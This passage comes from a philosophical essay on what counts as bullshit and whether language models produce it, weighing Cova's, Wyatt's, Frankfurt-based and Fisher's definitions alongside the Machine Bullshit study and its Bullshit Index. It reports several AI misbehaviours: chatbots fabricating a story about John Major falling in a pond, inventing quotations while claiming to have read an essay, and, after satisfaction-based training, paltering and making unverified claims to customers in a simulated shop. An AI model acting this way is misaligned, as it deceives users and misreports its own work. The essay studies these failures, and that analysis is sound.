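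These examples are a problem for process-based accounts because the process lacks the usual faults. The menu writer cares whether the names are true. The writer also cares about the question under discussion, since the menu tells diners what the restaurant serves, whereas Carson's politician avoids her question. Accounts based on carelessness have the same problem. The philosopher Victor Moberger defines bullshit by a lack of conscientiousness about truth, but Cova points out that the menu writer probably asked the chef about each dish and had the staff check the result.

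A defender of Frankfurt could say that the writer is indifferent to what the name implies. Cova replies that the name would still be bullshit if the writer meant to mislead people, and that it may imply nothing definite beyond a general impression of luxury. The second point works less well for the CV, which specifically implies that the applicant was in charge of the data. But the applicant knows this is false and wants the employer to believe it, so the CV looks more like deception than indifference.

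### Interest, competence and inspection

On Cova's definition, a claim is bullshit if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone presents it as an interesting contribution to an inquiry, or it appears to be one at first sight.
2. A minimally competent inquirer who looked more closely would find its contribution much less interesting.

An *interesting* contribution gives a surprising or illuminating answer to a question that matters to people. It may bring unexpected news or help people make sense of what they already knew. Cova admits relying on an intuitive understanding of the word, because whether something is interesting depends on how people respond to it.

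A *minimally competent* inquirer has a basic grasp of the terms in the claim and of any theory behind them, can spot obviously bad arguments, and knows what most people in their community know. The standard therefore varies with time and place. The claim that the Earth is at the centre of the solar system is bullshit in Europe today but was not in the fifteenth century.

In *closer inspection*, the inquirer first asks what the claim really means, then looks for easily accessible information about whether it is trivial and whether it is true, or at least supported by reasonable evidence.

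Wyatt discusses a version of the menu case in which Shane, a New Zealander who speaks little French, visits a grand restaurant in Nice. He points at a line on the menu and asks what it is. The waiter answers in English that it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", so Shane orders it and is very disappointed when the dish turns out to be sardines.

The answer seems interesting because Shane wants to know what he would be eating, and the name suggests something complex and unusual. A minimally competent inquirer would need only ordinary knowledge of food and some idea of how restaurants describe it. By asking what the name means, they could work out that the prince is a fish and that the sauce is made from a Provençal fruit, probably olives. Asking the waiter what is on the plate would then reveal that the dish is sardines, which the name described accurately but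 made sound like much more.

A claim can also disappoint by being meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to find evidence for, or irrelevant to the discussion. Cova uses irrelevance to account for evasive answers. Some claims seem interesting only because they have two readings, one true but dull and the other exciting but plainly false. Cohen had noticed such claims in the writings of Althusser's followers, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls them "deepities". "Age is only a number" might be one, since it is trivial as a remark about how people state their age but false as a remark about what ageing does to the body.

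The definition also separates lies that are bullshit from lies that are not. In Cova's example, an unfaithful husband has to explain where he was at noon. If he says he had lunch with Bob from accounting, that is only a lie, and he hopes it is too dull to invite questions. If he says he had lunch with Barack Obama, the lie is also bullshit.

### Why bullshit spreads

Cova argues that this account explains the spread of bullshit better than process-based accounts do. Exaggerated reference letters succeed because they are more interesting, so even professors who despise exaggeration write them to help their students compete with applicants who have such letters. Calling these professors indifferent to truth explains little, since they usually care about it.

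Frankfurt thought bullshitting could make the bullshitter lose interest in the facts. Cova suggests that bullshit can have a similar effect on its audience, because people enjoy it only as long as they do not look too closely. Studies have found that people who rate randomly generated aphorisms as more profound also report feeling more moved by them, which suggests that the aphorisms give pleasure. Cova conjectures that people avoid checking them to preserve that pleasure, but the studies do not show this.

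One of Cova's own verdicts is hard to reconcile with an output-based definition. Someone with no idea whether help is coming tells a badly injured person that it is, to keep their spirits up. Cova says this is definitely bullshit. But suppose an ambulance is two streets away. A bystander who looked into the claim would find it true and very important to the injured person. Its only fault is that the speaker had no grounds for it, which is a fact about how the speaker came to say it. Cova would do better to say that the sentence is bullshit only if no help is coming.

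### Bullshitting as making an impression

If bullshit is a kind of product, the simplest definition of bullshitting would be "intentionally producing bullshit". Cova rejects this definition because people can bullshit an audience without producing any bullshit. The pseudo-expert who recites correct facts does this, as does a public figure who condemns others from a defensible moral position but cares only about looking good. Perfume advertisements often show beautiful images and make no claims, yet viewers may still feel that the company is bullshitting them.

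In all these cases, people want to make an impression. Cova first considers the view that people bullshit when they care more about the general impression their communication makes than about which particular claims the audience will accept. But this would include an excellent job applicant who has no need to exaggerate and mainly wants to impress the employer. So Cova adds that bullshitters must be aware that they have no good reason to think what they communicate justifies the impression. The impression need not be favourable to anyone. For example, Vladimir Putin's phrase "special military operation" was meant to make an invasion sound less terrible.

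This second definition again depends on what the speaker cares about and is aware of. A sincere mystic may write pages of bullshit without bullshitting anyone, because he thinks the impression of depth is justified. A random generator can also produce bullshit, but it could be bullshitting only if it had concerns and awareness.

### Wyatt's simpler definitions

At the Australasian Association of Philosophy conference in July 2026, Wyatt presented a version of the account intended for language models. Cova's definition of bullshitting would require such a model to communicate as well as to have concerns and awareness, so Wyatt defines both bullshit and bullshitting without mentioning attitudes:

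- An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it does not further any of the inquiry's aims.
- Something is bullshitting if and only if it is running a process that produces bullshit more often than not.

The first definition resembles one by Michael Wreen, who rejected both Black's and Frankfurt's accounts in *A P.S. on B.S* (2013). Easwaran quotes Wreen as defining bullshit as "noxious nonsense", where nonsense includes anything that does not help people understand a topic or solve the problem at hand. Wyatt drops the requirement that bullshit be noxious. He also lists features, such as vagueness, irrelevance, inaccuracy and fabrication, that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit because they tend to stop it from furthering the inquiry.

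The menu example is a problem for this definition. Shane wants to know whether the menu has anything he would like and can afford. Wyatt thinks the waiter's answer fits the definition because it furthers none of these aims and only misleads him. But "Prince of the Seas" tells Shane that the dish comes from the sea, which would be useful if he hated fish. The inflated CV likewise tells an employer that the applicant has worked with data. If bullshit may not further *any* aim of the inquiry, a pompous answer that gives even one small piece of useful information doesn't count as bullshit. Cova's definition avoids this problem because it compares what a claim seems to contribute with what it really contributes, so a claim can be bullshit even if it contributes something.

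Wyatt's examples of processes that usually produce bullshit include speculating about unfamiliar subjects and writing the script for a car commercial. Such a process can occasionally produce something useful, so bullshitting does not always result in bullshit. This allows for lucky exceptions, but Cova's pseudo-expert reliably tells lay people facts that are true and new to them. That furthers their inquiry, so by Wyatt's definition the pseudo-expert is not bullshitting. By the same definition, a clerk who honestly reads out train times from an old timetable is bullshitting if most of the times have changed.

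The verdict also depends on how the process is described. Wyatt imagines a language model that was trained only on medical articles and always gives a direct answer, even when it has no relevant information. A user asks it when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. If the process is "answering users' questions", it may produce good answers most of the time, because most users may ask about medicine. If it is "answering questions about American history", it will usually produce bullshit. The definition doesn't specify which description to use, so it leaves open whether the model is bullshitting when it invents a birth year.

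The weak sense of "bullshitter" that Wyatt takes from Wreen requires only producing bullshit on some occasion. Wreen also has a stronger sense, which requires a disposition to produce it, and a version of each in which the person produces the bullshit deliberately. Wyatt sets the deliberate versions aside and makes the other two relative to a context. The medical model is disposed to produce bullshit when users ask it about Hemings, but a model that has learned a great deal about early American history, and answers only when it has the relevant information, is not. Wyatt concludes that language models are bullshitters "in only a rather weak sense".

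Even that condition may be too easy to satisfy, since a dispositional bullshitter in Wyatt's sense need only be disposed to produce *some* bullshit in the context. If mistakes count as bullshit, every witness with an imperfect memory is a dispositional bullshitter in court.

### Are honest mistakes bullshit?

Wyatt's definition doesn't exempt honest mistakes. In the bridge example (E), the chatbot looked up the opening year with care but still gave the wrong one. If the user needs the exact year for a plaque, the answer doesn't further that aim, and it may hinder it if the user stops looking. By this definition, the answer is therefore bullshit, just as it would have been if the chatbot had made up the year.

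Wyatt could reply that some mistakes further an inquiry. A date that is off by two years may be good enough for a user who only wants to know whether the bridge is older than the railway. In science, testing a bold hypothesis and finding it false can count as progress. But these replies do not help with the plaque. Wyatt could also accept the verdict and insist that "bullshit" describes the quality of an answer without blaming anyone. That would be consistent, but "bullshit" would then mean almost the same as "useless". If a careful librarian gave the same answer, most people would say only that the librarian had got the date wrong.

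Cova included the minimally competent inquirer partly to avoid counting honest failures as bullshit. It would be unfair, for example, to call someone's plausible hypothesis bullshit because a colleague disproved it after years of testing. The condition also excludes most well-researched mistakes, because someone who has researched a question well has usually checked the information that is easy to find, and a minimally competent inquirer who checked it again would probably miss the error too.

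This protection is incomplete. If the chatbot happened to open the one site with the wrong year for the bridge, and the first page of search results gives the right one, a quick check would expose the mistake. The answer could then be bullshit on Cova's definition, provided the date seemed interesting. If the right year is only in an unindexed box in the town archive, the same answer from the same search is not bullshit. Whether the answer is bullshit therefore depends on what other sources are available, however careful the chatbot is.

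### Does anyone have to offer it?

Wyatt's definition applies to assertions that are "offered" as contributions, and an offer usually requires someone to make it. The word "assertion" raises the same problem, because asserting is normally a communicative act. Yet Wyatt declined to apply Cova's definition of bullshitting to language models partly because it would require them to perform communicative acts. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider the idea that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions on their behalf. If so, a company might offer its chatbot's answers, but whether a text is bullshit would then depend partly on the text's relationship to the company.

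Wyatt could instead take "offered as a contribution" to mean that the text appears where a reader expects one, such as below a question. This would remove the need for a speaker, but whether a text is bullshit would no longer depend only on the text, since the same sentence could be bullshit below one question and not below another. That should not worry Wyatt much, because whether an assertion furthers an inquiry's aims already depends on the inquiry.

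The words "or appears" allow Cova's definition to avoid the difficulty. A randomly generated aphorism can appear interesting even though nobody presents it as anything. But Cova does not say to whom it must appear interesting. If one impressionable reader is enough, a shopping list could become bullshit when somebody mistakes it for a poem. A more sensible test would be how the text would strike a typical member of its likely audience. A critic would then need to know something about the readers but nothing about the author's state of mind.

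### When only a specialist could tell

Some claims seem impressive because most people cannot judge them. Cova discusses a psychological scale that mixes real scientific statements with fake ones. One real item is about the increase of entropy in thermodynamic processes, and a fake one says that under certain conditions "the capacity of that atomic structure disperses throughout the object". Cova could not tell which was which, but still classifies the fake as bullshit because most people who know the basic terms and theory could tell them apart.

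So being "minimally competent" can require a lot of knowledge. Nearly any adult is competent to assess a claim about cooking, but an inquirer may need to have studied some physics to assess one about thermodynamics. This standard also keeps technical writing from counting as bullshit just because it looks like bullshit. Easwaran observes that a few sentences full of jargon may be the quickest and most precise way for one academic to explain something to another. Someone who knows the terms can see that the sentences are informative, even if an outsider suspects bullshit.

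If a flaw is invisible even to people with this basic knowledge, the claim is not bullshit on Cova's definition. That seems right for a mathematician's honest proof with a subtle gap. It seems less satisfactory for a forger who invents drug trial results so skilfully that expert statisticians need two years to expose them. The results appear to be an important contribution and are worthless, yet only a clumsier forgery would be bullshit. Cova could reasonably say that the skilful forgery is a fraud and a lie, and that not every worthless text is bullshit. Wyatt's definition does count the forgery as bullshit if it furthers none of the aims of medical research, but only because the definition takes no account of how hard the fault is to find. It condemns the careful librarian for the same reason.

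On Cova's definition, a language model could therefore produce less bullshit without making fewer errors. If a new version made as many mistakes as the old one, but the mistakes were so plausible that only specialists could find them, fewer of its answers would be bullshit, and users would have more trouble knowing which to believe.

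## Whether something without attitudes can be indifferent to truth

Cova and Wyatt can call machine text bullshit because their definitions leave out Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth. Other writers want to keep indifference in the definition because they worry about how chatbots produce their answers, even the good ones. But indifference is normally an attitude, and chatbots may have no attitudes, so these writers need a substitute. They have proposed the mere absence of concern for truth, a function other than conveying truth, the lack of any check on an answer, and a statistical gap between what a system claims and what it seems to believe.

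### Nothing there to care

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater set off much of this debate in 2024. They wanted to replace the word "hallucination", which suggests that a chatbot misperceives something. They pointed out that a chatbot perceives nothing and produces false answers by the same process as true ones. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. *Soft bullshit* requires only this indifference, while *hard bullshit* also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and so meets both of Frankfurt's conditions.

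They argue by cases that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter, so that the conclusion won't depend on whether it has a mind:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they reflect its design, which aims at convincing text and not at accurate text, so it still does not intend to convey truths.
4. Therefore, ChatGPT does not intend to convey truths.
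5. Anything that produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
6. Therefore, ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its statements are true, which makes it at least a soft bullshitter.

Hicks and colleagues leave the fifth step unstated. As worded here, it is false, because liars do not intend to convey truths either, yet they are far from indifferent to the truth. The gap is easy to repair, since something without intentions cannot lie, and hardly anyone thinks that ChatGPT generally aims at falsehood.

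The third step is a bigger problem. Hicks and colleagues described a system trained to predict the next word. They could treat its accuracy as a by-product, since true continuations are often likely ones and good human bullshit also contains some truth. According to Wyatt, the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan objected in 2025 that models fine-tuned for correctness do appear to track the truth. If such a model has intentions that reflect its design, it may well intend to give correct answers. In that case, the argument works only for a model without intentions.

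Many people find that case convincing on its own. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* says that a chatbot asked for the capital of Canada does not care about giving the right answer, because "There's nothing there to do the caring." *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), a piece in the college newspaper The Bachelor, concludes that all of a language model's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even though most of it is true, because the model takes no interest in anything.

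Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that a rock has no interest in truth either, and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that is usually meaningful, and that it appears to perform speech acts independently of its users and designers. They also distinguish it from a pen or a dictionary, which a bluffing student may use but which creates nothing without the student.

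This answer excludes rocks but includes things like railway departure boards. A board displays sentences such as "The 9.15 to Leeds is on time" without anyone typing them. The sentences are meaningful, and the board doesn't care whether they are true. If that is enough for soft bullshit, the board produces it even when every train leaves as announced. The board exists to inform passengers and gets its data from the railway, but neither fact bears on whether it cares about truth.

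Gunkel and Coghlan also object to the comparison with human bullshitters, who are capable of caring about truth even when they do not care whether a particular statement is true. As Wyatt puts their point, it is highly contentious whether language models have that capacity, so the analogy is questionable. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, likewise objects that the charge of bullshit misapplies Frankfurt's concept to something that is not an agent.

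Several words for shortcomings don't apply to everything that lacks the quality in question, as this objection requires. A stone cannot see, but it isn't blind, and a newborn baby has never told the truth but isn't dishonest. "Indifferent" is used more loosely, since people do say that the sea is indifferent to who drowns in it, so Hicks and colleagues are not misusing English. But nobody thinks worse of the sea for its indifference, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter has done something wrong.

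Wyatt allows that it may one day make sense to describe language models in much more human terms. If a model turned out to be capable of caring about truth, Gunkel and Coghlan's objection would no longer apply to it. But Hicks and colleagues could no longer argue that the model has no mind and so doesn't care about truth, and they would have to look at what it does instead.

### What the system is for

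Hicks and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. Their argument relies on function. A heart's function is to pump blood, although nobody intends it to, because natural selection favoured hearts that did. Developers shaped ChatGPT in a process that resembles selection, and its main function is to imitate human speech. If this function gives it anything like an intention, they argue, it is the intention to seem like an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and purposes. It would then be misleading people about its agenda by seeming to have one.

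"ChatGPT is bullshit" also draws on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The paper argues that people who treat ChatGPT as wanting to tell the truth will predict its behaviour badly, while those who treat it as a hard bullshitter will better foresee its mistakes.

A deceptive function does not require a mind. Harmless hoverflies, for example, have wasp-like stripes because the stripes fool birds. It is less clear that ChatGPT's function is to pass for a person, since a chatbot that readily tells users it is a computer program would perform that function badly.

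Seeming to know things is a more plausible function. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that a system "whose reward function is indifferent to truth is already bullshitting", and calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". DeVilling blames reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters prefer full, confident answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound confident. In one exchange from October 2024, a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m. It reported that it had no access to the time only after the user challenged it.

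This proposal attributes the indifference to the reward rather than the model. A reward cannot care about anything either, but it can be indifferent in the sense that it gives the same score to a true answer and an equally pleasing false one. Developers can test for this indifference, and it comes in degrees. DeVilling overstates the case in holding that human raters' signals encode no truth at all, because raters can mark down errors they notice. A reward for matching a stored correct answer is not indifferent in this sense. Many models have been through several kinds of training, so somebody has to decide which kind determines a model's function.

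In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge uses theories of function to argue against Hicks and colleagues. One is Larry Wright's, on which a thing's function is roughly whatever it does that explains why it is there. Another comes from Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it, which designers typically pass on to users. In a shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), Routledge compares language models to a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but that response helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

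Either theory can easily explain why finding north is a function of a compass. People make compasses because they help with finding north, and buyers plan to use them for that. Much of this applies to chatbots too. A company that sells one as a research assistant is offering a plan for using it that depends on true answers. Wright's theory may even apply inside the model, where training may have preserved whatever links "Spain" to "Madrid" because it gave the right word. False answers then look like malfunctions, as when a compass points the wrong way near a magnet. Hicks and colleagues deny that anything has malfunctioned when ChatGPT says something false.

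The comparison also shows how indirect tracking can fail. A reader commented under Routledge's article that a compass becomes more erratic closer to the pole. The needle still points somewhere, so a hiker may not notice. Similarly, a language model can still produce confident-sounding sentences on subjects that few people have written about. This is a serious problem for its reliability, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent to truth, any more than a compass's errors near the pole show that it is indifferent to north.

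Routledge also argues that Frankfurt's concept "loses its moral bite" without an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script and a singer performing a song are indifferent to the truth of the words, but they are hardly bullshitting. These examples would refute the definition of soft bullshit if it covered all utterances. Wyatt presumes that Hicks and colleagues mean only assertions. That restriction would exclude the actor and the singer, but it would not clearly exclude a chatbot, whose users take its answers as information.

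Routledge is still right that something has to explain why disregard for truth is objectionable in some cases and harmless in others. A function alone does not explain this. If developers reward pleasing answers because they want a popular product, the ulterior motive belongs to the developers.

### No check on the answer

Fisher looks for the counterpart of indifference in how a system produces an answer. People who care about truth let the available information stop them from saying some things, so she asks whether anything in the system restricts its answers in the same way. On her definition, a system is *mindlessly bullshitting* when, in response to a prompt that seeks facts, it issues content it has not assessed for truth or falsity. Requests for bedtime stories are excluded because they don't seek facts. She writes of "issuing" content because she doubts that a mindless program can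 say anything in the full sense.

In her main example, from October 2023, she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described one. It said that at a garden party or similar occasion in the summer of 1992, Major had stepped too close to a pond, probably hidden by foliage, and had come out soaked and smiling while photographers took pictures. Given the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident and that she might be misremembering.

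It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, but she adds in a note that it apparently had not, because other users had still obtained false stories from the same or similar prompts. A system that only predicts text can produce "There is no record of such an incident" as easily as the story about the pond, so a sensible answer is not evidence that it checked. By Fisher's definition, the November reply may have been mindless bullshitting too.

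She describes several procedures that would count as assessing an answer:

- The system could hold back a draft, compare it with published material, and remove or flag whatever does not fit.
- It could retrieve a statement from an outside source and pass it on.
- It could send a question about the distance between two cities to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes the answer from their coordinates.

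A claim can be false and come from a poor source without being bullshit. People who repeat a mistake from a bad newspaper are not bullshitting, and Fisher treats machines the same way. She imagines a system that assesses its drafts for truth and releases only the false ones. She would not count this as bullshitting, because the system would be doing something like lying.

Chatbots now routinely search the web and run code, so Fisher's verdict often varies between sentences. Suppose a chatbot gets a ferry's time from the operator's website and adds, from its training alone, that the crossing takes two hours. For Fisher, only the second claim is mindless bullshitting, even if both are correct.

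Computer verification of proofs is the strictest kind of check. Lean is a language in which people and programs can write proofs so precisely that software can verify every step. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in Lean. Under Fisher's definition, releasing that formal theorem could not count as bullshitting. However, the check does not show that the formal statement correctly translates the conjecture, and it does not cover what a model may add about the proof in English.

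The definition also gives an awkward result if the model issued the English version of its proof before the Lean check, without assessing it in some other way. The model then counts as mindlessly bullshitting, even though the proof is correct.

If bullshit is merely the absence of concern for truth, the Lean check doesn't affect whether the theorem is bullshit. If the system that wrote the proof cares about nothing, its theorem is soft bullshit, just like the story about the pond. This view is consistent, but it makes "soft bullshit" a poor guide to what anyone should believe.

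Hicks and colleagues doubted that tools could solve the problem. A model that consults a database writes its query as it writes everything else, by estimating what is likely to come next. It may therefore write the wrong query or misinterpret the result. Some of the checks Fisher mentions use one language model to examine the output of another, which will not help if predicting text never amounts to assessing it.

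A defender of Fisher can reply that the check must affect the answer. To test this for the ferry, someone could change the time on the website and see whether the chatbot's answer changes. If it does, the source constrained the answer, whatever the model was doing internally. A system that runs a search and then gives the answer it would have given anyway has not assessed anything. Lean avoids the difficulty because the program that verifies the steps does not work by predicting text.

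It is harder to say how recent the assessment has to be. Most people who say that Paris is the capital of France do not assess the claim as they say it. They learned it long ago from sources they had reason to trust, and it would be odd to accuse them of bullshitting. Training might do the same for a model, especially if developers rewarded it for correct answers about geography. But Fisher's definition requires an assessment of the content the system issues, and training may have tested the model on other questions. If she counted training as assessment, a well-trained model might hardly ever bullshit. Otherwise, she would have to explain why people may rely on memory and models may not. One possible reason is that people often notice when they do not remember something, whereas nothing stopped ChatGPT from describing the pond.

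### Claims that ignore beliefs

Fisher's definition applies to one answer at a time. The computer scientist Kaiqu Liang and colleagues instead propose, in *Machine Bullshit*, a measure of a model's tendency over many statements, which they call the *Bullshit Index*. For each statement, they need the probability $p$ that the model internally gives to its being true, and the model's explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

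$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{(m_1 - m_0)\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{s}$$

Here $r$ is the point-biserial correlation between $p$ and $y$, the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two quantities can only be 0 or 1. The average probability is $m_1$ for statements the model claims are true and $m_0$ for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the probabilities is $s$, and the share of statements the model claims are true is $q$. The vertical bars remove the sign of $r$, so an index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the probabilities in one direction or the other, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated.

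Suppose three speakers give the same probabilities to four statements but make different claims about them:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Honest speaker's claim | true | true | false | false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Consistent liar's claim | false | false | true | true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
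| Bullshitter's claim | true | false | false | true | 0 | 1 |

The honest speaker's averages are 0.85 and 0.15, which differ by 0.7. The standard deviation is about 0.354, and $q$ is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.7 ÷ 0.354 × 0.5, or about 0.99. For the liar, the averages swap, so the correlation becomes −0.99, but the index stays the same. Frankfurt's contrast requires this, because a consistent liar is guided by the truth as much as an honest person is. Anyone who knew the liar's policy could recover his opinions by reversing his claims. The bullshitter's averages are both 0.5, so his claims carry no information about what he thinks.

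The index resembles the test that Stokke and Fallis used for Louise, who would have forecast rain in Chicago whatever she believed. But the formula gives no result in the extreme case of a seller who answers yes to every question. He never claims that a statement is false, so one of the averages does not exist. Someone would have to stipulate that his index is 1.

Liang and colleagues' main experiment simulated a shop in which a customer wanted a product with a certain feature and the assistant had private information about the cheapest of three products. Each of 1,200 scenarios had three versions, making 3,600 in total. The information showed that the product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left the question open. They then compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions further trained with reinforcement learning for immediate user satisfaction. Another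 language model classified the assistant's claims. To estimate $p$, they asked the assistant multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of its response.

The results for Llama-3-8b show how often it claimed that the product had the feature:

| Assistant's information | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
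| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 after the training, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Evaluators were also more satisfied and gave more than 80% of the responses the top rating. *Machine Bullshit* attributes the change mainly to a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, because the models' internal estimates had not worsened to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can separate a model's claims from its information, but weak evidence about the size of the effect in current systems, which are much larger and also go through other kinds of training.

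The index would miss Carson's politician, because her statements match her beliefs. Liang and colleagues also use a taxonomy of four kinds of bullshit, which they adapted from the work of Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West:

- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent text without substance, such as praise for the "style, charm, and adventure" of a red car.
- *Paltering* is the use of true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the high risks.
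- *Weasel words* avoid a firm commitment, as in the claim that a product "may" help in "some" cases.
- *Unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence, for example that a drone service makes deliveries much faster.

In the simulated shop, all four became more common after the training. Paltering increased most, by 57.8%, and became more harmful to customers. Its estimated effect on how well purchases served customers went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unverified claims hardly changed. In a separate set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, the increases were only about 8% to 10%.

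Asking models to reason before answering did not reliably help. For GPT-4o-mini, it increased empty rhetoric by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Longer reasoning is therefore no substitute for the kind of check Fisher has in mind.

The taxonomy is a less direct measure of indifference than the index, because a palterer has to choose true statements carefully and a hedge such as "may help in some cases" can be exactly what the evidence supports. People also found the categories hard to apply, and their agreement with one another was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model that did the classifying matched the majority of people in 70% to 90% of cases, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy when people agree so little.

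The main difficulty for the index is whether $p$ is a belief. *Machine Bullshit* calls it an "effective belief" and rejects the view of Bergstrom and the biologist Brandon Ogbunu that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense. If $p$ is a belief, the index does bring an attitude back, and it applies Frankfurt's idea to systems that have part of a mind. People who deny that models have beliefs can still calculate the index, but for them it only compares two kinds of output, the answers to multiple-choice questions and the claims made to customers. A mismatch between those is inconsistency, and it shows indifference to truth only if the multiple-choice answers are the model's best estimate of what is true.

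*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* asks which features a representation inside a language model would need in order to be a belief, such as carrying information or being connected to action. The second feature is a problem for the index. A high score means that $p$ has little influence on what the model tells people, and telling people things is most of what a chatbot does, so a higher score weakens the case for calling $p$ a belief. Liang and colleagues could reply that human beliefs also fail to guide some of what people say. An advertiser who praises a pill she believes is useless still shows that belief by never taking it herself. For a chatbot, one would similarly want to see $p$ guide something besides its answers to multiple-choice questions.

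The experiment also includes a measure that does not involve beliefs. The researchers calculated how strongly the assistant's claims depended on the product information they had given it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after the training. Someone who thinks models have no attitudes can accept this result as it stands. But the measure works only where investigators control the information, so it could not easily be used for questions a model answers from its training.

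### What remains of Frankfurt's complaint

Frankfurt's complaint about bullshitters is that they could have tried to get things right, did not, and passed themselves off as people who had.

If indifference to truth is only an absence of concern, it involves very little of the bullshitter's fault, because something that cannot care has not failed to try. Hicks and colleagues think the danger remains, because talk without concern for truth weakens respect for the difference between true and false whether or not anyone intends to deceive. But that is a worry about consequences, and an absence of concern does not always have them. A departure board has no concern for truth, yet an accurate one does not weaken anyone's respect for that difference.

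DeVilling's functional account keeps the pretence. A system that developers reward for sounding informed will produce text that looks like the result of an effort to find out, even when there was none. Fisher's definition keeps the failure to try, the fault Frankfurt's Wittgenstein found in Pascal, although Fisher suggests we might refrain from judging a machine morally for it. The Bullshit Index keeps the difference between bullshitting and lying. In the simulated shop, it also captured something like knowing better, because the model's own estimates often conflicted with what it told customers. But the index describes a pattern over many claims, so a customer could not use it to object to a single answer.

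Fisher leaves open whether the distinctive danger of bullshitting lies in issuing content without regard for truth or in the bullshitter's mind and character. If it lies in issuing such content, a chatbot can be as dangerous as Frankfurt's orator without having any attitudes. If it lies in mind and character, the complaint must be about someone who could have done better. When a chatbot cannot care about truth, that someone would have to be a person, such as the developer who chose the reward or the manager who released the system without a check.

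## Whether bullshit needs a speaker, and who the speaker would be

Fisher argues that granting that a chatbot is indifferent to truth, simply because it cares about nothing, "only pushes the problem one step back". Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth of what he says, so bullshit requires someone who says something. On the standard view, which goes back to Grice, saying something takes the right kind of intention. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to form the word "hi", but in neither case has anyone said anything. If a chatbot has no intentions either, it says nothing, so it cannot be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

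Fisher notes that the same objection threatens the rivals to Frankfurt's account. For Stokke and Fallis, a bullshitter contributes an answer, and for Briciu, a bullshitter communicates something. Easwaran defines honest speakers and liars by what they believe and what they want the hearer to believe, then adds, "Otherwise, a speaker is bullshitting." A system without beliefs or intentions falls into this last category if it counts as a speaker, as would anything else that lacks them.

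One response to the objection is that chatbots do have the intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* reports Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent, which asserts things and has beliefs and desires. If they are right, every analysis of human bullshitting applies directly to ChatGPT. Other responses rely on much weaker assumptions.

### Meaning without a speaker

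A sentence's conventional meaning can differ from what anyone had in mind. In an example from *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. The nurse carries out a test on a patient at four, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Intentions do not even determine which words a person produces, since someone who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat". On this account, a sound or mark counts as a word because of the process that selected it and a history that links it to earlier uses. A language model has such a process, unlike wind and waves.

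This reply is enough for output-based analyses, because it lets Cohen's critic paraphrase a chatbot's sentence or add a "not" to it. If the outputs had no meaning, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would be as impossible to clarify as a string of scrambled words, and everything a chatbot produced would be bullshit by Cohen's definition.

If an output has meaning, critics can also call it false. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it answered that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. Someone who thinks the answer was meaningless can say only that it was likely to mislead her. The "I" in the answer can have a meaning without a speaker, although the word normally refers to one. When a bottle is labelled "I'm recyclable", readers know that "I" means the bottle without supposing that it speaks.

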